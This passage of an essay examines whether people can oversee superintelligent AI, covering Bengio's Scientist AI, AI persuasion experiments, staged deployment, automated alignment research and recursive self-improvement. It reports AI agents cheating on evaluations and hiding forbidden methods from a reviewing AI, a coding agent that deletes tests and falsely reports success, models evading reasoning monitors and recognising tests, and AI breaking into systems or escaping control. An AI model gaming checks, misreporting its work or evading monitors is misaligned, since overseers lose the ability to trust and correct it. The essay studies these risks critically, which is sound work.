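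His successor, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and verification. The original plan also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but she now considers timely international agreement on that less likely. The programme has turned first to cybersecurity, where an earlier American project set a precedent. That project used formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, on real vehicles, and the software withstood sustained attacks, even on a crewed helicopter.

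Such tools may make society harder to attack, but they do not guarantee that a superintelligence would be safe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents verifiable world models as a vision for the next generation of agents.

Ammann says that as machines do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. ARIA is funding software that would help them by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Instead of judging each of the AI's actions, overseers would have to judge beforehand whether a superintelligence could find loopholes in a written definition of harm.

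### A predictor with no aims

Yoshua Bengio proposes removing an AI's motive to search for loopholes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced his "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and pursue no goals of its own. He launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it.

Bengio and colleagues set out the design in three stages:

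1. Software turns the training data into statements that separate claims from facts. "The minister said the dam is safe" goes in as something a person said. "The dam is safe" is a hypothesis whose probability the system must estimate. The aim is for the system to explain why people say things, without learning to say them itself.
2. Training rewards the system for how well it accounts for a fixed body of data, and never for what happens after people hear its answers. RLHF, in contrast, rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.
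3. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, a guardrail asks the same system how much this would raise the chance of a specified harm. It withholds anything above a set limit.

The paper's main theorem is that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get a serious harm past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors would do this, and nothing in the training favours them.

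A predictor counts as safe here if it agrees with what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data. If the data made a harmful new chemical look harmless, both would be wrong, and the predictor would still count as safe. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

People would have to decide which harms the guardrail looks for and where to set the limit, because the mathematics doesn't determine either. The limit applies to the rise in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds of an event with probability q are q/(1 − q). If the limit were 2, using natural logarithms, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised a risk from one in a billion to one in ten million (a rise of about 4.6) but release one that raised a risk from 50 to 80 per cent (a rise of about 1.4). A limit low enough to block the second answer would also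 block more answers that do almost no harm.

By late 2026, LawZero had a theory but had not published a complete system. The July paper lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into statements but gives no finished algorithm for it. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that the system was still being built. Bengio wants to demonstrate the method first and then find the money to train it at the scale of the leading models. He says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

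That would close the gap between the agent and its monitor, but it would leave people relying on a monitor more intelligent than they are. Engineers can at least inspect the code and data before the system exists to see whether the training process rewards it for the effects of its answers.

People could still attach the predictor to an agent despite the theorem. The 2025 proposal also describes using the predictor as a research tool to help build superintelligent AI more safely. The developers would then be taking advice from an AI on one of the most important decisions they could face.

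### Letting the machine work out what people want

Bostrom takes the idea of advice much further in *Superintelligence* (2014). People of earlier centuries held moral views that now seem terrible, and he thinks people today are probably also wrong about something important. Programmers who wrote their own values into a superintelligence could make those errors permanent. He recommends indirect normativity, which means giving the AI a procedure for working out what should be done instead of specifying the goal itself. He supports this with a principle of epistemic deference, which says that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true than theirs on most topics.

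The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act on these extrapolated wants where they agreed.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) illustrates this with a man named Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's procedure would leave out the desire because Bob wishes to be rid of it. Goertzel's alternative is to find a compact and consistent set of values close to those humanity already holds. It would also leave out the desire, but because the desire is presumably rare.

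The two procedures give the same answer about the Martians but could give different answers to many other questions. A prejudice that most people have and wish they didn't have might survive Goertzel's procedure but not Yudkowsky's. Before the superintelligence could help, somebody would have to choose between the procedures, and decide whose wishes count and what to do when even idealised wishes conflict. Nobody has turned either procedure into a working system.

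People must describe what the machines should look for, and do so clearly enough to be confident that the machines will find it. But people are confused about their ideals, and communities disagree about them. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold call this the "getting started" problem.

Bostrom considers adding a final check, in which people see a forecast of the outcome and can veto it. This might catch an obvious disaster. But the people checking would depend on an AI's forecast of a world they might not understand.

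### Whom to take counsel from

The classical account of prudence gives deference some support. Docility, the part of prudence concerned with taking counsel, lets people accept some things without checking them for themselves. Aquinas repeats Aristotle's advice to heed the opinions of experienced and prudent people even when they offer no proof, and warns against despising such opinions out of pride. A developer who ignored good advice merely because a machine had given it would be imprudent.

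But Aristotle advises listening to prudent people, and a listener first has to identify them. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only someone who knows medicine can tell a real doctor from a quack. If so, people who lack good judgement can't make up for it by choosing a good adviser, because choosing one takes good judgement.

An adviser's intelligence doesn't solve this problem if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to what Aristotle calls cleverness. On this view, a system could be very intelligent and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

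Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent mind would not necessarily discover what is morally right and want to do it. Even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, a brilliant planner might lack whatever it takes to understand them, or might have some other desire strong enough to override that motivation.

His thesis covers only what is possible, not how likely bad aims are. Goertzel and Pitt cite one writer who thinks a superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about people, and another who thinks greater intelligence brings greater cooperation. An AI trained on human writing might turn out well. But as long as high intelligence can be combined with bad aims and nobody knows how likely that is, an adviser's intelligence is no evidence of its good will.

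Some researchers therefore want to build AI that is wise. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that are too ambiguous, novel or uncertain to solve by calculation. They stress metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. It includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's viewpoints and adapting to context. They find current AI weak at metacognition and argue that improving it would make AI more reliable and cooperative.

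An adviser that could recognize the limits of its knowledge would be worth having. But that skill is also useful to a swindler, as is the ability to see things from his victim's viewpoint. Without a good goal, these skills are part of cleverness rather than prudence.

The questioning of goals is central to Chang's *Architectural Wisdom* (2026). His example is a coding agent that is told to clean up a repository, deletes the tests and inconvenient files, and reports success. He proposes a layer above the system's ordinary reasoning that would have to consider, before any action, how far ahead its consequences extend, whom they affect and whether anyone could undo them. These considerations resemble Aquinas's foresight, circumspection and caution.

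Chang argues from cases, including Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and leaves experiments to later work. He doesn't claim that his layer could determine the moral truth. It would refer hard cases and changes of values to legitimate human governance, so the people whose judgement was in doubt would still make the hardest decisions.

### Trusting experts by their record

Socrates' argument can't be quite right, because people without medical training often choose good doctors. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained how in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an astronomer predicted. Goldman lists track records among five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use. The others are the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, the verdicts of those who certify experts,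 and the experts' interests and biases.

An AI adviser's record would still be better evidence of its ability than of its aims. With human experts, people also use what they know about human interests to judge aims. A patient knows that a surgeon has nothing to gain from her death and would lose his licence for causing it deliberately. She knows this because surgeons want roughly what other people want and live under the same laws, but nobody could assume either of an AI.

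Agreement among other advisers helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If three independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. Three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes are still right only 90 per cent of the time. Different companies' models might do better, but they learn from much of the same text. Certification is also difficult, because the system might recognise that it is being examined.

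The adviser's arguments are still available as evidence. A layperson who can't follow every step may still notice which expert answers objections and which one evades them. This works only if the expert who argues better is more likely to be right.

### How advice moves its hearers

A study from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities gives reason to doubt that it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

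In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI persuaders, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, still did better than every human group:

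| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average improved by 1 point, which could have been chance. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

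The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants couldn't reliably tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

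When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about topics they hadn't prepared. A safety board with weeks to study a proposal, staff to check it and the right to consult others would probably resist persuasion better.

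But an overseer may have to make an irreversible decision the same afternoon, before the advice's effect fades. The AIs in the study were ordinary commercial models, and a superintelligence would by definition be more persuasive. Overseers therefore can't treat feeling convinced as evidence that the advice is good.

As a precaution, the study suggests making the AI adviser write briefly and slowly, and checking each claim before reading the next. But when the researchers restricted the AI, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, and the AI was still as persuasive as the coached champions.

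### Safety at the expense of autonomy

Suppose all these difficulties were solved and people had a superintelligence with better moral judgement than their own. Price and Vold think safety requires something like this, because people treat one another and other creatures badly, and a machine that merely shared human values would amplify those failings. But people who let such a machine guide them might lose their autonomy, which Price and Vold call the "destination" problem. They might live in "a well-curated moral zoo", where machines limited their choices so skilfully that nobody noticed.

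They admit that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as when societies abolished slavery and child labour. They also see the trade-off in more ordinary decisions. An AI that allocated a health service's resources might be fairer and more efficient than people, but senior doctors would lose some discretion.

A hospital director who consults an AI, weighs its advice and then decides is exercising docility, and she still judges and commands. If she instead carries out whatever it recommends, she gives up both acts. Her hospital may run better, but the improvement won't be due to her prudence. If Vallor is right about moral deskilling, she will also become less able to tell when the advice is wrong.

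Whether it is prudent to trust someone on imperfect evidence depends largely on whether the trust can be withdrawn. A patient can reasonably trust a surgeon on such evidence because she can refuse the next operation or find another surgeon. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's procedures would have people hand over far more control, perhaps irreversibly. To keep the option of withdrawing their trust, people would need a system that allowed them to do so even when it rated their decision as almost certainly a mistake. Indirect normativity would then also need this property, called corrigibility, which would let people overrule the system even when it was right.

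## Does proceeding gradually keep each step within human judgement?

People who can withdraw their trust can risk extending it a little at a time, and many AI developers hope to approach superintelligence this way. They would only have to judge the next system, slightly more capable than one they already knew, instead of having to judge a system far beyond human ability today. Each step would also give them some of the experience that, according to the argument against prudent oversight, they would lack.

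### Piecemeal engineering

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper defended making political changes in small steps. He contrasted the utopian engineer, who rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with the piecemeal engineer, who reforms one institution, compares the result with what he expected, and adjusts. Popper thought people know too little about society to do anything else. Someone who changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which effect, so he can't learn from his mistakes.

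The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials already proceed gradually. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, see what happens and choose again. Lindblom thought this was often wiser than trying to analyse every option, because officials learn from earlier steps what similar steps will do and can usually undo an error fairly quickly. People who disagree about ultimate ends can often agree on the next step, which would help with AI, since nobody can write down exactly what a superintelligence should aim for.

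Popper's examples were reforms such as unemployment insurance and arbitration courts. He observed that if one of them goes wrong, the damage is not very great and readjustment is not very difficult. His argument therefore applies to AI only if AI's failures are also small, visible and reversible.

### Releasing AI in stages

OpenAI has long made a similar case for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems instead of developing a single very powerful one in secret. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to understand the technology and regulate it. The company also learns from how people use its systems. He added that OpenAI might change this policy if the risks of release came to outweigh the benefits.

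The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the transition to be gradual whether or not anyone plans it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similarly slow pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also deny that very capable AI must escape control, because engineers can do more than give machines the right goals. They can also use many other controls, such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work.

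They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments of June 2026 are some evidence against the second prediction but don't refute it, because giving part of a £1 bonus to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests.

The spread of electricity is a good guide to how fast AI will change hospitals and factories, but less so for AI laboratories, where the people who build a new system can start using it the same day. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could improve quickly while the rest of the economy is still adapting to older models.

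### Each generation helps with the next

The most ambitious gradual plan would use AI to do the safety research that people can't do quickly enough, or perhaps at all. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out a version of it before criticising it:

1. Developers build AI agents that can do practical safety research, such as designing and running experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
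2. The agents and human researchers gather evidence about whether the next, more capable generation is scheming.
3. If the evidence is good enough, developers put the new generation to work on the same question about its own successor.
4. People hand over more of the research as the agents improve, and most of it once the agents do every part better than they do.

Researchers call this bootstrapping. Its defenders hope that if each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to make it safe. Bootstrapping resembles nested oversight, except that the trusted system studies its successor before release as well as monitoring it afterwards.

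Chen, Wen and Kirchner worked with Anthropic to test one part of the plan, and published the results in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten familiar faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a remedy, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and received a score. The agents posted their results on a shared forum so they could build on one another's work.

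The score was the fraction of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result that the remedy closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The researchers used a geometric mean, so a remedy that did well on two benchmarks but made no improvement on the third scored zero. They also kept one benchmark hidden, and had another AI read each remedy's code to check that the agent hadn't trained on test questions or copied a better-behaved model.

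The agents found a remedy for each of the ten faults, and every remedy also worked on the hidden benchmark and on a model at least 1.8 times as large. According to Anthropic, the remedies closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. On deception the agents averaged 85 per cent, while six human researchers' proposals averaged 20 per cent. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, since their best method did only about 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The human researchers also had up to eight hours to devise one idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for remedies, and people then refine them.

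They also tried bootstrapping on a small scale. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to correct an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so this was a very small step.

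The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden method from the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the attempts that involved cheating produced a winning remedy. The researchers detected the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and they warn that an agent that tried harder to hide it might succeed.

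The check for side effects was also loose. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's research blog, explains that the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The treated models became worse at following exact instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No one tested whether the remedies would survive long further training on other tasks.

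Most importantly, people had already described these ten faults and built tests for them. A superintelligence's most dangerous fault might be one that no one has a test for. The experiment shows that AI can do useful safety research when success is easy to measure, but the bootstrapping plan will eventually depend on AI doing such research when it isn't.

### Errors that accumulate

A plan can be risky even when each step is likely to be safe. Suppose developers take ten steps to superintelligence, and each has an independent 95% chance of preserving safety. The chance that all ten preserve it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each step's chance is 99%, the overall chance is about 90%.

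Smaller steps help only if the risk of a step shrinks faster than its size. If developers take twenty steps of half the size, each with half the risk (2.5%), the chance that every step succeeds is 0.975^20, which is still about 0.60. If halving a step cut its risk to a quarter, that chance would rise to about 0.78. This is plausible because a successor that closely resembles a familiar system should be much easier to check.

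Correction between steps makes more difference. If overseers find and repair a fraction c of failures before the next step, the chance that a step leaves a lasting failure falls from 0.05 to 0.05 × (1 − c). Repairing four failures in five lowers that chance to 0.01 and raises the chance of completing ten steps without a lasting failure to 0.90. This calculation expresses Popper's point that a piecemeal reformer can make many mistakes as long as he notices most of them in time.

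Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that people would notice enough of an AI's errors. Much safety research consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future, more capable system. Training an agent to satisfy human reviewers removes only the errors they can see. An AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for, such as saving a secret test under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

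Scientists have made bad judgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after decades of experiment and theory. They were able to correct the mistake because nothing terrible happened while they were wrong. But if safety researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe, its developers may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

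The evidence can mislead even if every experiment is sound. Suppose five tests each miss a scheming model one time in five. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it only about 3 times in 10,000. But if all five work only when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it does, the chance that all five miss it is at least 10 per cent. Safety assessments that rely on thousands of AI-run experiments could contain many such shared assumptions, particularly if copies of one model designed and interpreted the experiments. In the main part of Chen's study, for instance, one Claude model proposed the remedies, and another conducted the conversational audits and judged the results.

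A defender of bootstrapping can answer that the calculation of 0.60 also assumed independence. If the same fact about a design determined whether every step went well, all ten would succeed together 95 per cent of the time. That dependence would improve the odds of the whole sequence but weaken correction, since a fault that got past the first check would get past the later ones too. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, though they think neither is ready. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't, or use scalable oversight to break hard tasks into easier ones.

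The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks people should get help from AI but calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". Creating the AI that did the research would be the last alignment work people did, and everything afterwards would depend on how well they did it. Bootstrapping could make that task easier by postponing it until the tools were better, but it would still require human judgement.

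### The one real try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that what people learn on the early steps may not apply to the one that matters most, when an AI first becomes able to defeat its makers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can experiment freely before that step, but that their methods have to work on the first try once they reach it. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

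As a rule of thumb, if a system has passed 300 independent trials without a failure, people can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. But that figure may not hold once the system can escape correction, since it may have behaved well only because it was too weak to do otherwise.

The natural reply is that no sharp line separates the two periods. An AI might be able to break out of a test environment but not survive long outside it, or deceive a tired reviewer but not a whole security team. Some systems will probably try to evade control before they are good enough to succeed, and people can learn from those attempts. The incidents of 2026 support this. After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, the company added tests that target this behaviour directly.

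The same incidents also support Yudkowsky and Soares. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it still finds the most worrying behaviours hard to identify in advance. It learned about them from failures it could survive. Gradual development is supposed to work this way, but it can do so only while failures remain survivable.

The strength of the objection depends on how capabilities grow. If clumsy escape attempts always came well before competent ones, developers would have many partial tries at preventing escape. If ability jumped suddenly, or a system waited until it was likely to succeed, they would have closer to one. Nobody can currently rule out either possibility, so a prudent developer could not treat a run of harmless failures as proof that the next would be harmless. The developer might instead use each failure to work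 out how much harm a more capable system could have done in the same position.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if every failure were survivable, people might understand a technology only when it was too late to change it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in everyday life that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

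Iterative deployment eases the first half of the dilemma, because people discover the effects of AI sooner than they would if laboratories kept it secret. But it makes the second half worse, because every release brings in more users who come to depend on the product. The researchers who build it already show signs of this dependence. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* that it asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. A laboratory that discovered a serious fault in these agents would find it hard to switch them off.

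Collingridge advised people to favour technologies they can still change cheaply after discovering a mistake, and to keep alternatives available, rather than rely on better forecasts, which he did not think would solve the problem. A hospital that follows this advice could use an AI to plan its operations but also keep staff who can do the planning and practise it regularly. The hospital would have to pay for this even in years when nothing went wrong. His advice also assumes that the technology does not resist change. That would be true of a corrigible AI, but a superintelligence that was not corrigible would present a worse problem than the expense of change in his dilemma.

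### Giving control away sensibly

The last objection is that people could lose control of their future through a long series of ordinary decisions, even if no AI resists human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to keep people satisfied. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from automated companies would depend less on its citizens' consent. Citizens who had lost economic power would also find it harder to regain it through politics.

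Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, makes a similar argument in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than human rivals can, even when those rivals use AI. If people only slow the business down, its managers have a strong reason to step aside. Each decision can make sense on its own, but together they could leave people without effective authority over most of civilisation. Ball calls the widespread belief that this is inevitable "the silent consensus". He rejects it, arguing that a citizen does not lose his standing because his neighbour has better judgement.

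This objection is awkward for anyone who thinks prudence means judging each step well. Every manager might deliberate carefully about her own company and choose rightly, and together they could still produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen. This is a failure of what Aquinas calls political prudence, since nobody in the story is responsible for the common good.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial reply. They expect companies to keep control of AI because poorly controlled AI would make too many costly errors to be worth using. This is a good reason to expect companies to supervise unreliable systems, but it gives them no reason to keep supervising a system that makes fewer errors than its supervisors, which is the case Ball describes. A better reply is that these decisions usually remain reversible for some time. Voters and owners could reserve certain powers for people, such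 as the power to dismiss an AI manager, before they came to depend on it. But they may be unwilling to do so if it would put them at a disadvantage against competitors who did not.

### How fast the steps come

Popper and Lindblom assumed that people would have time to study one step before taking the next. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016, uses invented numbers to show how much that time could vary. If AI gained two points a year on a scale where the average person scores 100 and Einstein scores 200, people would have fifty years to work with machines that were cleverer than most of them but not all. If the average person instead scored 98 and Einstein 100, that period would last one year.

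The best-known attempt to measure the real pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. METR records how long skilled people take over tasks, mostly in software and related research. It then estimates the length of task that an AI completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. METR put this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for some recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long.

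By mid-2026, several estimates suggested that the horizon was doubling about every four months. At that rate it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months, the time between the signing of an Illinois law on AI audits and the first audits it requires. If the best model could do a two-day task when the governor signed the law, the best model at the first audit could do a task of about nine working weeks. At the slower rate METR measured over 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow about sixfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once laboratories could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning.

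The 23-fold increase in task length shows how quickly experience goes out of date. An auditor who learned to supervise the two-day model would have to decide whether any of that experience applied to its successor. But the increase doesn't mean that danger has also grown 23-fold. Translating an encyclopedia takes years but harms nobody, and a command that deletes a hospital's records takes seconds to type. The horizon also doesn't measure what a system will try to do, what it has access to, or how well people watch it. And a system that succeeds half the time might be very useful to a researcher who can discard the failures, but much less useful to a burglar who gets caught at the first failure.

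### Is AI already improving itself?

Recursive self-improvement, the cycle that I. J. Good proposed in 1965, could make the steps come even faster. By late 2026, researchers had good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, but not that it could continue the process alone.

Much of this evidence comes from eleven weeks that METR spent examining Anthropic, with access to staff and confidential data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from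 AI* reports, and saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. If both estimates are right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Other figures point towards acceleration. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that the company also classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model with "High" capability for AI self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

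However, Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other laboratories' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the work, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the evidence could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

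Self-reports are weaker evidence. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. Either the employees exaggerated, or something else, such as the time experiments take to run, now limits the work. In May 2026, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, and found the report's conclusion inadequately supported.

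Ball distinguishes weak from strong recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor by itself. Ball finds ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. Consistent with this, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise found that research had not established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

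Even strong recursion need not produce an explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop does not by itself determine the rate of growth. Suppose one unit of progress makes research productive enough to yield r more units, which yield r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − r). With r at 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain before progress levels off, and with r at 0.9 it multiplies the gain by ten. Progress continues without limit only if r stays at 1 or above. We can't infer r from a measured doubling of speed, because the next improvement may be harder to find than the last.

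Even weak recursion can make steps too fast or too complicated for people to judge. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The members filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from better computer security to stopping an AI from colonising most of the universe, apparently because they had very different outcomes in mind. He also doubts that approving each step would keep people in control. If experienced judges hesitate to overrule a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk, developers may hesitate even more to overrule a superhuman AI that labels its successor safe.

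METR also found that the public had never used the models behind the acceleration. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. A laboratory can therefore be several steps ahead while its releases look gradual, and the public and its regulators can learn only from the steps they see.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed making the pace of AI development depend on safety. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Gradual development would then be required rather than just predicted, and developers would have a reason to stop, which neither iterative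 deployment nor bootstrapping gives them by itself.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the system. By that standard, its latest step went partly in the wrong direction. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A developer that took the proposed rule seriously would have to treat such results as a reason to delay the next model. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep careful companies from losing ground when they wait, but that works only if their rivals wait too.

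## Can institutions be more prudent than the people in them?

Gradual development depends on institutions, because laboratories will wait for one another only if somebody sets the terms and checks that everyone keeps them. Institutions might also make up for the limits of the people in them. Aquinas divided prudence into counsel, judgement and command, and an organisation can assign each to different people. Engineers can advise a company's board, outside auditors can check the advice, and a minister who couldn't do either job can still order a halt.

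### How laypeople direct experts

Few legislators could set interest rates well, so many legislatures leave the job to an independent central bank. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains how they keep some control over it. The bank publishes its minutes, and its head has to testify before legislators, whose staff economists help them question the answers. Anyone can see whether inflation is close to its target. If the head performs badly, politicians can appoint somebody else. A 1989 law in New Zealand let the government dismiss the central bank's governor for doing too little to meet the agreed target.

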